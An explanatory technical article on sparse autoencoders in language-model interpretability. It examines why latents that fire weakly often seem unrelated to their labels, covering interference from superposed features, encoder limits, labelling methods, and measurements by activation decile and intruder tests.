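# Why weak activations of sparse autoencoder latents look unrelated to their labels

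## How a latent comes to fire weakly

A large language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer, each token has a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, that later layers use in their computations. Interpretability researchers want to know what these numbers, or combinations of them, represent.

Single coordinates of an activation vector are hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore usually look for directions in the space of activation vectors instead. A feature, in this sense, is a property that the model represents as a direction. The vector for a token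 is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes the superposition hypothesis as the idea that networks use almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. On a flat sheet, two directions can be at right angles, but any third must lean towards or away from at least one of them. In a space of hundreds of dimensions the lean can be slight, but once features outnumber dimensions, not every pair can be perpendicular. A model can still work despite this overlap because features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present on any one token.

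A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on these vectors in the hope of recovering the directions. It rebuilds each vector from a few active units, called latents, drawn from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with fewer than 300 active on the average token. Many papers also call latents "features", but Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) distinguish the two terms in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. The distinction matters here because much of the dispute over weak activations is about whether a given latent matches any feature at all.

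A latent's short label usually fits the text when the latent fires strongly, but often seems unrelated to the text when it fires weakly. For example, when a latent for Arabic script in Bricken and colleagues' model fired strongly, the text was Arabic 98% of the time, compared with 25% when the latent was barely active.

### Encoder, decoder and training

A latent has two directions, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats the pair as the proper unit of study. The encoder direction $w_i$ determines when latent $i$ fires. The decoder direction $u_i$ is what the latent adds to the reconstruction when it does. For an activation vector $x$ the SAE computes

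$$z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i, \qquad f_i = \sigma(z_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, u_i .$$

Here $z_i$ is the pre-activation, $b_i$ a learned constant called the bias, $f_i$ the activation, $c$ a constant offset and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction. (Some SAEs subtract $c$ from $x$ before encoding it, which only changes the value of $b_i$.) The function $\sigma$ sets small or negative values to zero, and designs differ in how it does so:

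- ReLU passes every positive pre-activation unchanged and turns every negative one into zero.
- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, brought to SAEs, passes a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a positive threshold learned for that latent, and otherwise gives zero.
- TopK, the choice of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets all the others to zero.

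Both Anthropic groups used ReLU, so in their SAEs a pre-activation of any size above zero counts as firing.

Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss. In Bricken and colleagues' version, which holds every $u_i$ at length one, the loss is the average over the data of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds $\lambda$ to the loss for every unit of activation. This keeps most latents at zero and also causes shrinkage, a systematic underestimate of the activations that remain. Neither term refers to concepts or labels. If latents match human concepts, it is because such latents happen to reconstruct the vectors with low loss.

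$w_i$ and $u_i$ differ because they serve different purposes. Bricken and colleagues had three latents for different kinds of base64 text (binary data written in ordinary characters). The latents' decoder directions were close together, but training had tilted their encoder directions further apart, which helps keep each latent from firing on the others' text. A replication published alongside their paper found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions, where 1 would mean that they point the same way.

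### Labels, and what counts as weak

Another language model usually writes the label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that first runs the SAE over ten million tokens of text. An explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, then receives forty 32-token snippets on which the latent fired, with the firing tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. It has to state concisely what the snippets share. One latent fired on phrases about circling back and being forced to retreat, and on the word "regression". The explainer labelled it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal.

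A latent's label depends on the snippets used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples yields a concise label that describes those examples well but the rest of the activation range badly. Using examples from the whole range can yield a label too broad to be informative. Bricken and colleagues used ten examples from the top of the range, two from each of twelve lower intervals, five random texts, and ten texts in which the tokens that most strongly activate the latent appeared in other contexts.

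A weak activation is a non-zero activation low in the latent's own range, but researchers divide that range in two ways. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) rank the examples on which a latent fires and divide them into deciles, ten groups of equal size. Bricken and colleagues, in their hand-scored analysis, used eleven evenly spaced intervals between zero and the latent's maximum. The two methods can group the same activations very differently. For example, if a latent fires on 1,000 tokens with a maximum of 11, and 700 of those activations are below 1, the lowest interval contains the bottom seven deciles. If the strongest 100 activations run from 3 to 11, the top decile alone covers eight intervals. A finding about this latent's bottom interval would therefore describe 70% of its firings, while a finding about its bottom decile would describe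 only 10%.

Both scales also include only the activations that $\sigma$ leaves nonzero. Under JumpReLU, the bottom decile starts at the threshold, so its weakest examples may have pre-activations that would be well above the bottom of a ReLU latent's range.

Specificity is how often the labelled concept is present when the latent fires, and one can compute it separately for each band of activation strength. This requires a way to judge whether the concept is present. For Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues could use the characters themselves. For more abstract concepts, Templeton and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, grade each text against a rubric. Sensitivity is how often the latent fires when the concept is present. A latent that misses half of all Arabic text can still be perfectly specific. Paulo and colleagues use "specificity" differently, to mean how well a label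 lets a reader rule out texts on which the latent stays at zero.

### The terms of the pre-activation

Suppose that features really are directions. Write $d_j$ for the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ for its strength on the token in question, zero if it is absent. The activation vector is then

$$x = \sum_j a_j d_j + e ,$$

where the remainder $e$ holds everything that no feature accounts for, any constant offset included. Suppose also that latent $i$ is the SAE's counterpart of feature $i$. Its pre-activation is

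$$z_i = a_i\,(w_i \cdot d_i) \;+\; \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(w_i \cdot d_j) \;+\; w_i \cdot e \;+\; b_i .$$

This is just the dot product expanded term by term, so it holds regardless of how well the SAE was trained. The SAE passes on only a single number, $f_i$, and the four contributions can't be separated from it.

Contributions of a fixed size from other features are most noticeable when a latent fires weakly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$, $b_i = -0.3$ and $e = 0$. Feature $i$ is absent, but three others are present with strengths 4, 3 and 5, and their overlaps with $w_i$ are 0.10, 0.15 and −0.05. They contribute 0.40 + 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.60, so the latent fires at 0.3 after the bias. It would also fire at 0.3 if the three were absent and feature $i$ were present with a strength of 0.6. If feature $i$ had a strength of 8, the same three features would move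 the activation from 7.7 to 8.3, a change that someone reading the examples would not notice.

Interference here means the sum over $j \neq i$, which is what the other features contribute to the latent's pre-activation. Some papers, among them *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), use the word for the overlap of two directions. The sum depends on the overlap between an encoder direction and a feature direction, and *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) points out that this makes interference directional, so one feature can strongly disturb a second feature's latent while the reverse effect is slight. Contributions can also cancel, as the third did above, so the size of the disturbance depends on which features occur together.

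The encoder can also contribute to weak activations through $w_i$, $b_i$ and the cut-off that $\sigma$ applies. If the bias is too high or the threshold too low, a small stray sum can make the latent fire. A more basic limitation is that the encoder computes each $z_i$ in one pass, without regard to what the other latents have explained. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes that finding the right sparse code can be hard even with a perfect dictionary, and that a good procedure needs "explaining away", in which evidence for one feature counts for less once other features already account for it. *AbsTopK* (2025) derives the SAE encoder as a single step of an iterative sparse-coding method, and further steps would give more accurate codes. The difference between the one-pass code and the best sparse code for the same dictionary is called the amortisation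 gap.

The first two explanations overlap, because interference produces the false evidence and the encoder does not correct for it. They differ in what would fix the problem. If the encoder is the cause, a better inference procedure with the same dictionary would remove the weak activation, but the weak activation would remain if the activation vector does not contain enough information to tell the features apart.

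Both explanations assume that latent $i$ has a feature of its own, but it may have none if the dictionary has divided concepts badly. An encoder direction that lies between $d_1$ and $d_2$ overlaps substantially with each, so no term in the equation can properly be called $a_i$. Bricken and colleagues raise a mild form of this possibility, in which a latent at a slight angle to the desired feature could behave inconsistently in its lower activation intervals and well in its upper ones. Training cannot always prevent bad divisions. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if two features always occur together in the data, no method that aims only at reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Other bad divisions include feature splitting, in which one broad concept is split among several narrower latents, and feature absorption, in which a general latent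 fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent has taken over its direction there.

On the graded membership view, a small $a_i$ is accurate. It is small because the model is less sure that the concept is present, because the concept is present in a milder form, or because the example is a marginal one. This requires features that come in degrees. Paulo and Belrose distinguish binary features, which are present or absent, from scalar features, which vary in intensity. A latent for a purely binary feature would have no lesser cases to represent. Researchers often read activation strength as intensity, but *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) leaves magnitude out of its default method on the grounds that nobody yet understands it well.

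A small real $a_i$ is not conclusive evidence of graded membership. Templeton and colleagues mention that overlapping directions could make it harder for the model itself to activate a feature on exactly the right examples. In that case, an earlier layer has accidentally written a little of $d_i$ into the vector, and the SAE's value for $a_i$ is correct even though the concept is absent from the text.

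The remainder, $w_i \cdot e$, gets less attention than the other terms. Gao and colleagues found that their scaling laws for reconstruction error fitted better when they included a floor below which the error does not fall, and they suggest unstructured noise in the activations as one possible reason. Such noise would also push some pre-activations over the cut-off without any feature causing it.

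A fifth possibility, which the equation does not include, is that the label is wrong. The Golden Gate Bridge latent that Templeton and colleagues describe seems to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. These activations don't match the label "Golden Gate Bridge", but they would match "San Francisco landmarks, especially the Golden Gate Bridge". Labels written from the strongest examples are especially prone to this error because the explainer model is not shown the weaker cases that the label would have to cover.

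Templeton and colleagues list graded membership, an imperfect dictionary, interference and a slightly mistaken label as possible explanations, without choosing among them. The cause may differ between latents in the same dictionary, or between two firings of the same latent. Because the contributions add, a single firing can also have more than one cause. If feature $i$ in the invented case above has a true strength of 0.3 and the interference is also 0.3, the latent again fires at 0.3, though either contribution alone would have left it at zero.

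## What has been measured from weak to strong activations

Latents are easiest to measure when a simple program can recognise their concept. For the Arabic-script latent, Bricken and colleagues scored each token by how much more likely it is in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole, then compared the scores with the latent's activation. Arabic made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. The share rose from 25% where the latent barely fired to 98% at activations above 5.

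Only 0.13% of the training tokens were Arabic, so a latent firing at random would hit Arabic about once in 770 firings. This latent's weakest activations hit Arabic once in four, so they are usually wrong but still far better than chance. Weak activations are also common. If at least 25% of firings were on Arabic in every part of the range, the overall share of 81% means that at least 23% of firings had an activation of 5 or below.

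Some of the apparent errors may come from the scoring. Arabic text contains spaces and punctuation that other scripts share, and a proxy that classifies text by its characters counts the latent's activations on them as errors. Bricken and colleagues saw this with a Hebrew latent, some of whose strong activations were on such characters, and with a DNA latent, whose proxy rejected sequences containing spaces. The base64 proxy was too broad, since it accepted hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary had a separate latent. But to produce a rise from 25% to 98%, the scoring errors would have to be concentrated among weak activations. That could happen if, for example, a latent fires more weakly on a comma in an Arabic sentence than on an Arabic letter. Scoring errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Hebrew latent also fired weakly on text in other scripts, which even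 a better proxy would not count as Hebrew.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second one-layer model that differed only in its random starting weights, and a dictionary for it. This dictionary also had an Arabic latent, whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the first. The second latent was more specific to Arabic script at activations between 0 and 1. The borderline cases of Arabic script are the same for both models, so some of the first latent's weak activations on non-Arabic text must come from the particular model or dictionary.

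### Human scores for eleven intervals

Bricken and colleagues chose these latents because they were easy to analyse, and few concepts are as easy to check as a script. For a broader sample, one of them, working blind, scored 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The score combined his confidence in an explanation, its specificity, how well it fitted the texts in the interval, and whether it also fitted the tokens that the unit made the model more likely to predict.

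Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of activations because earlier researchers had misinterpreted neurons. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things often seems to have one meaning in its strongest examples, while its other meanings appear at weaker activations. The median interval for latents scored 12, and they considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Among the latents, stronger intervals fitted the explanation better than weaker ones.

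This extends the Arabic result to latents that nobody had picked for their simplicity, but the sample is small. On average, the rater scored two or three of the eleven intervals for each unit, and he could have scored all eleven for at most 37 units. He also judged each interval against a hypothesis about the latent as a whole. If that hypothesis came mostly from the strong examples, the comparison was biased against the weak intervals.

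### Four latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues replaced the human rater with a language model, Claude 3 Opus, which let them measure abstract concepts on many more examples. They tested four latents, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For about 1,000 activations of each latent, Claude rated how well the text matched the latent's description, and the researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. Claude rated the text behind strong activations as highly consistent with the description for all four latents, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened.

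The weak examples are not enough to tell which of the explanations listed by Templeton and colleagues, from graded membership to a slightly mistaken label, is right. The brain sciences latent also fired on psychology and related philosophy, which are clearly close to the concept. The transit latent, which responds strongly to trains, ferries and tunnels, fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Perhaps it represents passage through something in general, and a through-hole is a remote case. But a reader or a language model that already knows the label can find a link like this between many pairs of things. For Arabic, the 0.13% base rate provides a comparison that helps rule this out. The ratings for Sonnet's latents have no such comparison, because they cover only text on which the latents fired.

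Templeton and colleagues selected the four latents for their straightforward interpretations and warn that they don't represent the dictionary as a whole. The ratings show that even latents with clear labels become less specific at weak activations, but they don't show how much specificity a typical latent loses.

### Labels scored decile by decile

Later studies sampled hundreds of latents and divided each one's activations into deciles. Ranking each latent's activations separately matters because latents also differ in strength. In dictionaries for CLIP, a model that links images with text, *From What to How* (2025) reports that latents with higher peak activations tend to have clearer top images. If the raw activations of many latents were pooled, the unclear latents would be concentrated at the weak end, and specificity would seem to fall there even if no single latent became less clear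 as its own activation fell.

In July 2024, EleutherAI published label scores by activation decile for 350 of the about 132,000 latents in a GPT-2 dictionary. Labels fitted weak activations less well than strong ones, and the drop was larger in coarser dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues then developed the method on newer models, including Google's Gemma 2 9B.

Each label was scored on 100 snippets that activated the latent, ten from each decile, and 100 that did not. In the detection test, a language model is given the label and a snippet and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in it. In the fuzzing test, some tokens in the snippet are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the latent. Every snippet drawn from a decile activates the latent, so detection accuracy on that decile is the share of its snippets that the model classifies as fitting the label,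 which estimates the decile's specificity.

Accuracy fell towards the weak deciles however Paulo and colleagues chose the examples for the label. It fell faster when the explainer had seen only the strongest ones. These labels were better at ruling out snippets on which the latent stayed at zero, but they missed more of the weak activations. Over the whole test the differences were small, as the median scores for more than 500 latents show. (The embedding score measures how well the similarity between label and snippet, as computed by a small model, separates activating text from the rest.)

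| Examples used to write the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Random sample of all activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The medians hide large effects on individual latents, in both directions. For one latent, the explainer wrote a label about buffers, things that separate or protect, when it was given the strongest examples. When it was given examples from across the range, it wrote a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The second label raised detection accuracy from 0.74 to 0.93. The link between Buffy and buffers seems to be spelling rather than meaning, so much of the apparent mismatch for this latent came from a first label that described a concept instead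 of a pattern of letters.

For another latent, the explainer used the strongest examples to write a label about food and leftovers, which had a detection accuracy of 0.89. The weaker examples in the wider sample obscured this pattern, and the explainer wrote a vague label about prepositions, articles and words of possession or quantity. That label scored 0.54, hardly better than a random one.

The food label could average 0.89 even if it didn't fit the weak activations at all. If a scorer accepted every snippet in the top eight deciles, rejected every snippet in the bottom two, and made no mistakes on the non-activating text, it would make 20 errors in 200 and score 0.90, even though the label had failed on the weakest fifth of the latent's activations.

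The decile scores have two further weaknesses. The first is that the explainer and scorer saw little context. Paulo and colleagues ran the model on passages of 256 tokens but showed the explainer and scorer only 32, and they expect their method to miss latents that depend on longer stretches of text. A weak activation might reflect a topic mentioned a hundred tokens earlier, in which case the label would be right even though the snippet looked unrelated. Changing the snippet length made little difference to the overall scores, which is somewhat reassuring, but they didn't break the comparison down by activation strength.

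The other weakness is that the non-activating snippets are too easy to rule out. Most latents fire on less than 0.1% of the data, so a random snippet usually has nothing in common with the label. A label can therefore be much too broad and still score almost as well. Some of the advantage of whole-range labels on weak activations may come from their breadth, since a vaguer description fits more text of any kind.

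In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders on the same models and text, with the same TopK rule, and labelled about 500 latents from each. A transcoder is built much like an SAE, but it learns to predict a component's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single vector. In one pair trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, the average fuzzing accuracy was 85.4% for the transcoder and 74.6% for the SAE. Label accuracy also fell more slowly towards weak activations in transcoders. Broader labels don't seem to explain these results, because the transcoder labels also produced fewer false positives, which one wouldn't expect if they were merely vaguer.

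Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose infer that transcoder latents probably respond to one concept over more of their activation range than SAE latents do. At the least, the size of the fall depends on the dictionary as well as on the text and the labelling method. The comparison doesn't identify the cause, because a transcoder's latents are computed from the component's input and the SAE's from its output, and these two vectors may differ in their features and in how those features overlap.

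### Measurements without labels

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that a label may score low because the latent has no coherent pattern or because the explainer missed the pattern. Their software collects labels from three explainer models and scores from three metrics to help human experts decide which fault is present. They distinguish three cases: the latent fires on a jumble of text, the label misses a shared context such as a topic or tone, or the label misses a surface pattern such as a shared part of a word. The buffer label would be an example of the third.

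Paulo and Belrose tested latents without using labels. They showed raters five snippets, four of which activated a latent at strengths from the same decile. Raters had to find the fifth, the intruder, which activated other latents but not this one. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy. The latents came from four TopK dictionaries for SmolLM2 135M, a small language model.

The researchers took the test themselves on 56 latents and found the intruder 65% of the time, rising to 78% on the highest deciles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents correlated with theirs at 0.85, though the researchers generally did somewhat better. Accuracy was up to 20% higher on the strongest decile than on the weakest, where it was still well above chance.

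Bad labels therefore can't fully explain the decline. If weak activations were as coherent as strong ones, removing the labels should have eliminated it. The result is also evidence against weak activations being pure noise, because if they were, raters couldn't have picked the intruder out of five random snippets.

Success on this test is still weaker evidence than a good specificity score, because the rater only has to notice something that four snippets share, which may not be what the strong examples share. If four weak snippets are about cooking, the rater could pick out the intruder even if the latent's strong activations are all about chemistry. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most interpretable latents stayed above 75% accuracy in the low deciles. That result is partly circular, since they ranked latents by an average that includes those deciles.

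*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the intruder test to 141 latents of a model that predicts protein structures, with six trials for every decile that contains enough examples. It counts a latent as interpretable if the rater finds the intruder in at least half of the trials across all deciles combined. A latent with 90% accuracy in its top four deciles and chance accuracy in the other six would average 48% and fail, while one with 50% accuracy in every decile would pass. The choice of latents also matters. An earlier comparison in the same project used latents that fire often, and almost none of them were clearly interpretable.

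Paulo and Belrose also used a version of the test that directly compares two parts of a latent's range. All five snippets activate the latent, but four come from one decile and the fifth from another. If most latents stood for a property that is either present or absent, the deciles would look alike and accuracy would stay near the 20% expected from guessing. If they stood for a property that varies in intensity, neighbouring deciles would be harder to tell apart than distant ones. It also shouldn't matter whether the odd one out is the weak snippet or the strong one.

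Neither pattern appeared. When four snippets came from the top decile and one from the bottom, Llama 3.1 70B identified the odd one 51% of the time. When four snippets were weak, it essentially never beat chance, whichever decile the fifth came from, and its accuracy fell to about 13% when the fifth was strong. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents can't be both binary and limited to one meaning. They also see no clear evidence of latents that simply measure intensity.

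They also tried a method that needs less compute, which compares snippets by their embeddings, a small model's numerical summaries of their content. It barely separated the deciles, except for the highest. They suspect that the token on which the latent fires carries most of the information about activation strength, while the surrounding text is much the same at every level. The small model's embeddings depend little on which token that is.

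The lopsided result with Llama suggests that strong examples are similar enough for a weak one to stand out among them, while weak examples are too varied for a strong one to stand out. Interference from many different features would produce this variety, but so would a real concept with a few typical cases and many kinds of marginal ones.

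## The view that other features leak in

Interference can make a latent fire weakly even if the dictionary is perfect and every feature is either fully present or absent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with very small networks trained to compress a list of known features and then recover it. One network had to store five features in two dimensions, and training spread their directions evenly around a circle, 72° apart. The overlap between two directions of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, so each feature overlaps with its two neighbours by 0.31 and with the other two by −0.81. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, reading the vector along a neighbour's direction gives 0.31, as if the neighbour were slightly present too.

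A ReLU with a negative bias can filter out leaks of this size. The ReLU turns the two negative readings into zero, and a bias of −0.31 does the same for the two positive ones. This works only when features occur one at a time. If both neighbours of an absent feature are present, their leaks add up to 0.62, and the absent feature's reading is still 0.31 after the bias. In the five-feature data, each feature was present 5% of the time, so two or more occurred together in about 2% of examples. In a language model, hundreds of features may be present on a single token.

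### The size of a random leak

Suppose that every feature direction is a random direction of length one in $d$ dimensions, and that each latent reads along its own feature's direction, so $w_i = d_i$. The overlap $w_i \cdot d_j$ with any other feature is then zero on average, because positive and negative values are equally likely. Its square averages $1/d$, because the squares of a unit vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special. If $k$ other features are present with a strength of 1, the leak into latent $i$ is the sum of $k$ independent overlaps, and their variances add:

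$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_i \cdot d_j\Big) = \frac{k}{d}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{k/d}.$$

With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the leak is 10/64, or about 0.156, compared with the reading of 1 that a present feature gives. A dictionary has many latents, and each has its own chance of an unusually large leak. A cut-off of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, a level that a normal variable exceeds about 0.07% of the time. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, that gives about 45 false firings per token. A cut-off of 0.75 is 4.8 standard deviations above zero and gives about 0.05 per token, or one every twenty tokens.

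Leaks also lower the readings of present features, so the higher cut-off misses more of them. At 0.75, about five of the 100 present features would fail to fire on a typical token, while at 0.5 almost none would. An SAE may therefore reconstruct the vector better with a lower cut-off, even though this allows some false firings.

Most false firings would be weak, because leaks become rarer very quickly as they get larger. With the cut-off at 0.5, about 95% of firings between 0.5 and 0.7 would be false, compared with about 0.25% of those above 0.7. Even features that are either fully present or absent would thus produce latents that are accurate when they fire strongly and mostly wrong when they fire weakly, which is roughly what researchers have measured. The gap in strength would be wider if the SAE set the cut-off with a bias of −0.5 and a ReLU, with false firings averaging an activation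 of about 0.04 and real ones 0.5.

The number of false firings depends heavily on the assumptions. If the strengths differ, the variance is the sum of the squared strengths divided by $d$, so a single strong feature can add more variance than dozens of ordinary ones. Raising one of the 100 features to a strength of 10 would double the variance and increase the false firings at a cut-off of 0.5 from 45 to about 760. The problem would be worst for rare features. With equal strengths and the same cut-off, every latent fires falsely on about 0.07% of tokens, however common its feature is. If the feature is present on only 0.01% of tokens, false firings outnumber real ones by seven to one.

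A model can't avoid these leaks by arranging its directions more evenly. For $N$ latents, make a table of the overlaps $w_i \cdot d_j$, with ones on the diagonal. The table has rank at most $d$, which forces its squared entries to add up to at least $N^2/d$. The average squared overlap between different features is therefore at least

$$\frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)}.$$

For 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, this bound means the typical overlap is at least 0.0151, only slightly less than the 0.0156 for random directions. The bound holds for any choice of encoder directions, so letting $w_i$ differ from $d_i$ can't bring the typical overlap below 0.0151.

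Arranging feature directions well can reduce the largest overlaps a little. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, construct directions whose largest overlap is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, compared with $\sqrt{\log d / d}$ for random directions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of synthetic tests for SAEs, treats the gap between random and ideal arrangements as negligible at practical widths. It also shows that the model's width $d$ matters much more than the number of features $N$, because the largest overlaps shrink as $1/\sqrt{d}$ but grow only as $\sqrt{\log N}$. Its synthetic model, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, has a typical nearest-neighbour overlap of about 0.15. Even trillions of random features would overlap less than this at the width of a modern language model, so small synthetic tests may exaggerate the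 problem of false firings in large models.

### Overlaps between related features

The bound limits the average over all pairs of features, but it doesn't determine which pairs overlap or whether their overlaps are positive or negative. If two features never occur together, a negative overlap between them causes no error because the ReLU removes it, and training can produce such overlaps. A positive overlap still makes the absent feature seem slightly present unless a bias or threshold removes the leak. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on sets of features that always occurred together, the features within a set became almost perpendicular if there were enough dimensions. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, so each made the other's reading negative.

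Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) found a similar pattern in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note they call very preliminary. Their network stored two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets never occurred together. The overlaps between sets varied more than those within a set and included some very large negative values. If language models arrange their features this way, features that tend to occur together leak into each other less than $\sqrt{k/d}$ suggests, and the large negative overlaps between other features cause no false firings.

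Training an SAE can have the same effect on its latents. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* measures the interaction of two latents as the product of three quantities: the overlap of their decoder directions, how often they fire together, and the average product of their activations when they do. It shows that in an SAE with no biases and identical, unit-length encoder and decoder directions, training pushes latents towards right angles only if they fire together. Experiments on Pythia 160M are consistent with this, and also show that SAEs with biases or separate encoder directions can leave more overlap between latents that fire together.

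Training does the least to prevent leaks from unusual combinations of features. Suppose that features of recipes and court rulings almost never occur together in the training data. Leaks that pass the cut-off only when both kinds of feature are present would then be rare during training, so training would do little to prevent them. A lawsuit over a recipe could therefore weakly activate latents that ordinary text does not, and these activations would look unrelated to the latents' labels.

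Some related features overlap more than random ones do. Elhage and colleagues found that when a network lacked room to make correlated features perpendicular, training placed them close together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this with more realistic data. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common function words, and recorded which of the 10,000 appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained small networks to compress and recover these lists.

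With only 200 dimensions, the directions of related words formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers penalised large weights. The months of the year formed a circle, with seasonal words beside the months when they are common. "December" therefore leaked into "Christmas", which usually improved the reconstruction because the two words often appear together. The leaks still produced some false positives, which a negative bias had to suppress.

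One close neighbour can leak more into a latent than hundreds of unrelated features combined. If "December" and "Christmas" overlapped by 0.3, "December" at a strength of 1 would contribute 0.3 to the Christmas latent. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical leak of that size would require about 370 random features.

Nobody knows which of these arrangements is most common in large language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that the geometry of small networks changes with the training objective and the correlations in the data. But Prieto and colleagues point out that the Anthropic groups found clusters of related latents in real dictionaries, which is hard to explain if training only minimises overlap.

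Structured overlaps also complicate comparisons between models. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes training ten small models on each of several kinds of data and comparing the overlaps between their class directions. The overlaps in one model had a correlation of about 0.17 with those in another when the inputs were uncorrelated, and 0.80 to 0.92 when the inputs were all correlated. The Arabic latents of two separately trained models differed in how specific their weak activations were, which is what random leaks would produce. But similar specificity wouldn't have ruled out interference, because two models trained on the same text may learn the same overlaps.

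### Whether the model or only the SAE confuses the features

The interference explanation has two versions. In the first, the activation vector is ambiguous about which features are present, and this ambiguity affects the later layers of the model as well as the SAE. In the second, the vector contains enough information to identify the features, and only the SAE decodes it incorrectly.

The five-feature network provides an example of the first version. When both neighbours of an absent feature are present with a strength of 1, their directions add up to 0.62 times the absent feature's direction. The absent feature alone, at a strength of 0.62, would produce the same vector. Given only this vector, one could do no better than guess the more common case.

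Elhage and colleagues also found a more complete loss of information. If a network has too little room for two correlated features, it may store only their sum, along one shared direction. When only one of them is present, with a strength of 1, the network recovers both at 0.5, and a latent for the shared direction fires half as strongly as it would if both were present. Someone who had labelled the latent after the absent feature would see a weak activation on an input that doesn't match the label.

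The 45 false firings in the random example belong to the second version. Without noise, the vector determines exactly which 100 features are present, even though 65,536 features share the space. If two different sets of 100 features could produce the same vector, subtracting one combination from the other would give a linear relation between at most 200 directions. But in 4,096 dimensions, any set of up to 4,096 random directions is linearly independent, so no such relation exists.

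*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) calculates a layer's number of "effective features" from how evenly its SAE latents share the total activation, and argues that interference is unavoidable once this number exceeds the number of neurons. If 65,536 latents were equally active in a layer of 4,096 neurons, there would be sixteen effective features for every neuron. These features would have to overlap, but they could still be told apart as long as few were present at a time.

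### Subtracting a known overlap

The main objection to the interference explanation is that a method with access to the dictionary can subtract the overlap between features instead of counting it as activation. Suppose two features' directions overlap by 0.15 and only the first feature is present, with a strength of 4. Projecting the vector onto the second direction gives 0.6. But four times the first direction already reproduces the vector exactly, so a sparse-coding method would give the second feature a value of zero. Overlap alone therefore can't explain why the second latent fires. The explanation also requires an encoder that fails to subtract the overlap, which may be true of one that computes all its pre-activations in a single pass.

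This objection seems right for random overlaps, but it is weaker for features whose directions lie close together. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) notes that when the directions in a dictionary overlap strongly, several sparse combinations can produce the same vector, so even a perfect method can't always recover the features' strengths.

The circle of months shows how this could happen. If the twelve directions lay exactly in a plane, 30° apart, January and March, each at a strength of 1, would add up to 1.73 times the direction of February. A method that prefers the fewest active features would choose February, even if the text mentioned only the other two months. The directions in Prieto and colleagues' network could also differ in other dimensions, so the confusion there could be less complete. But subtraction can recover less as a model compresses away more of the differences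 between directions.

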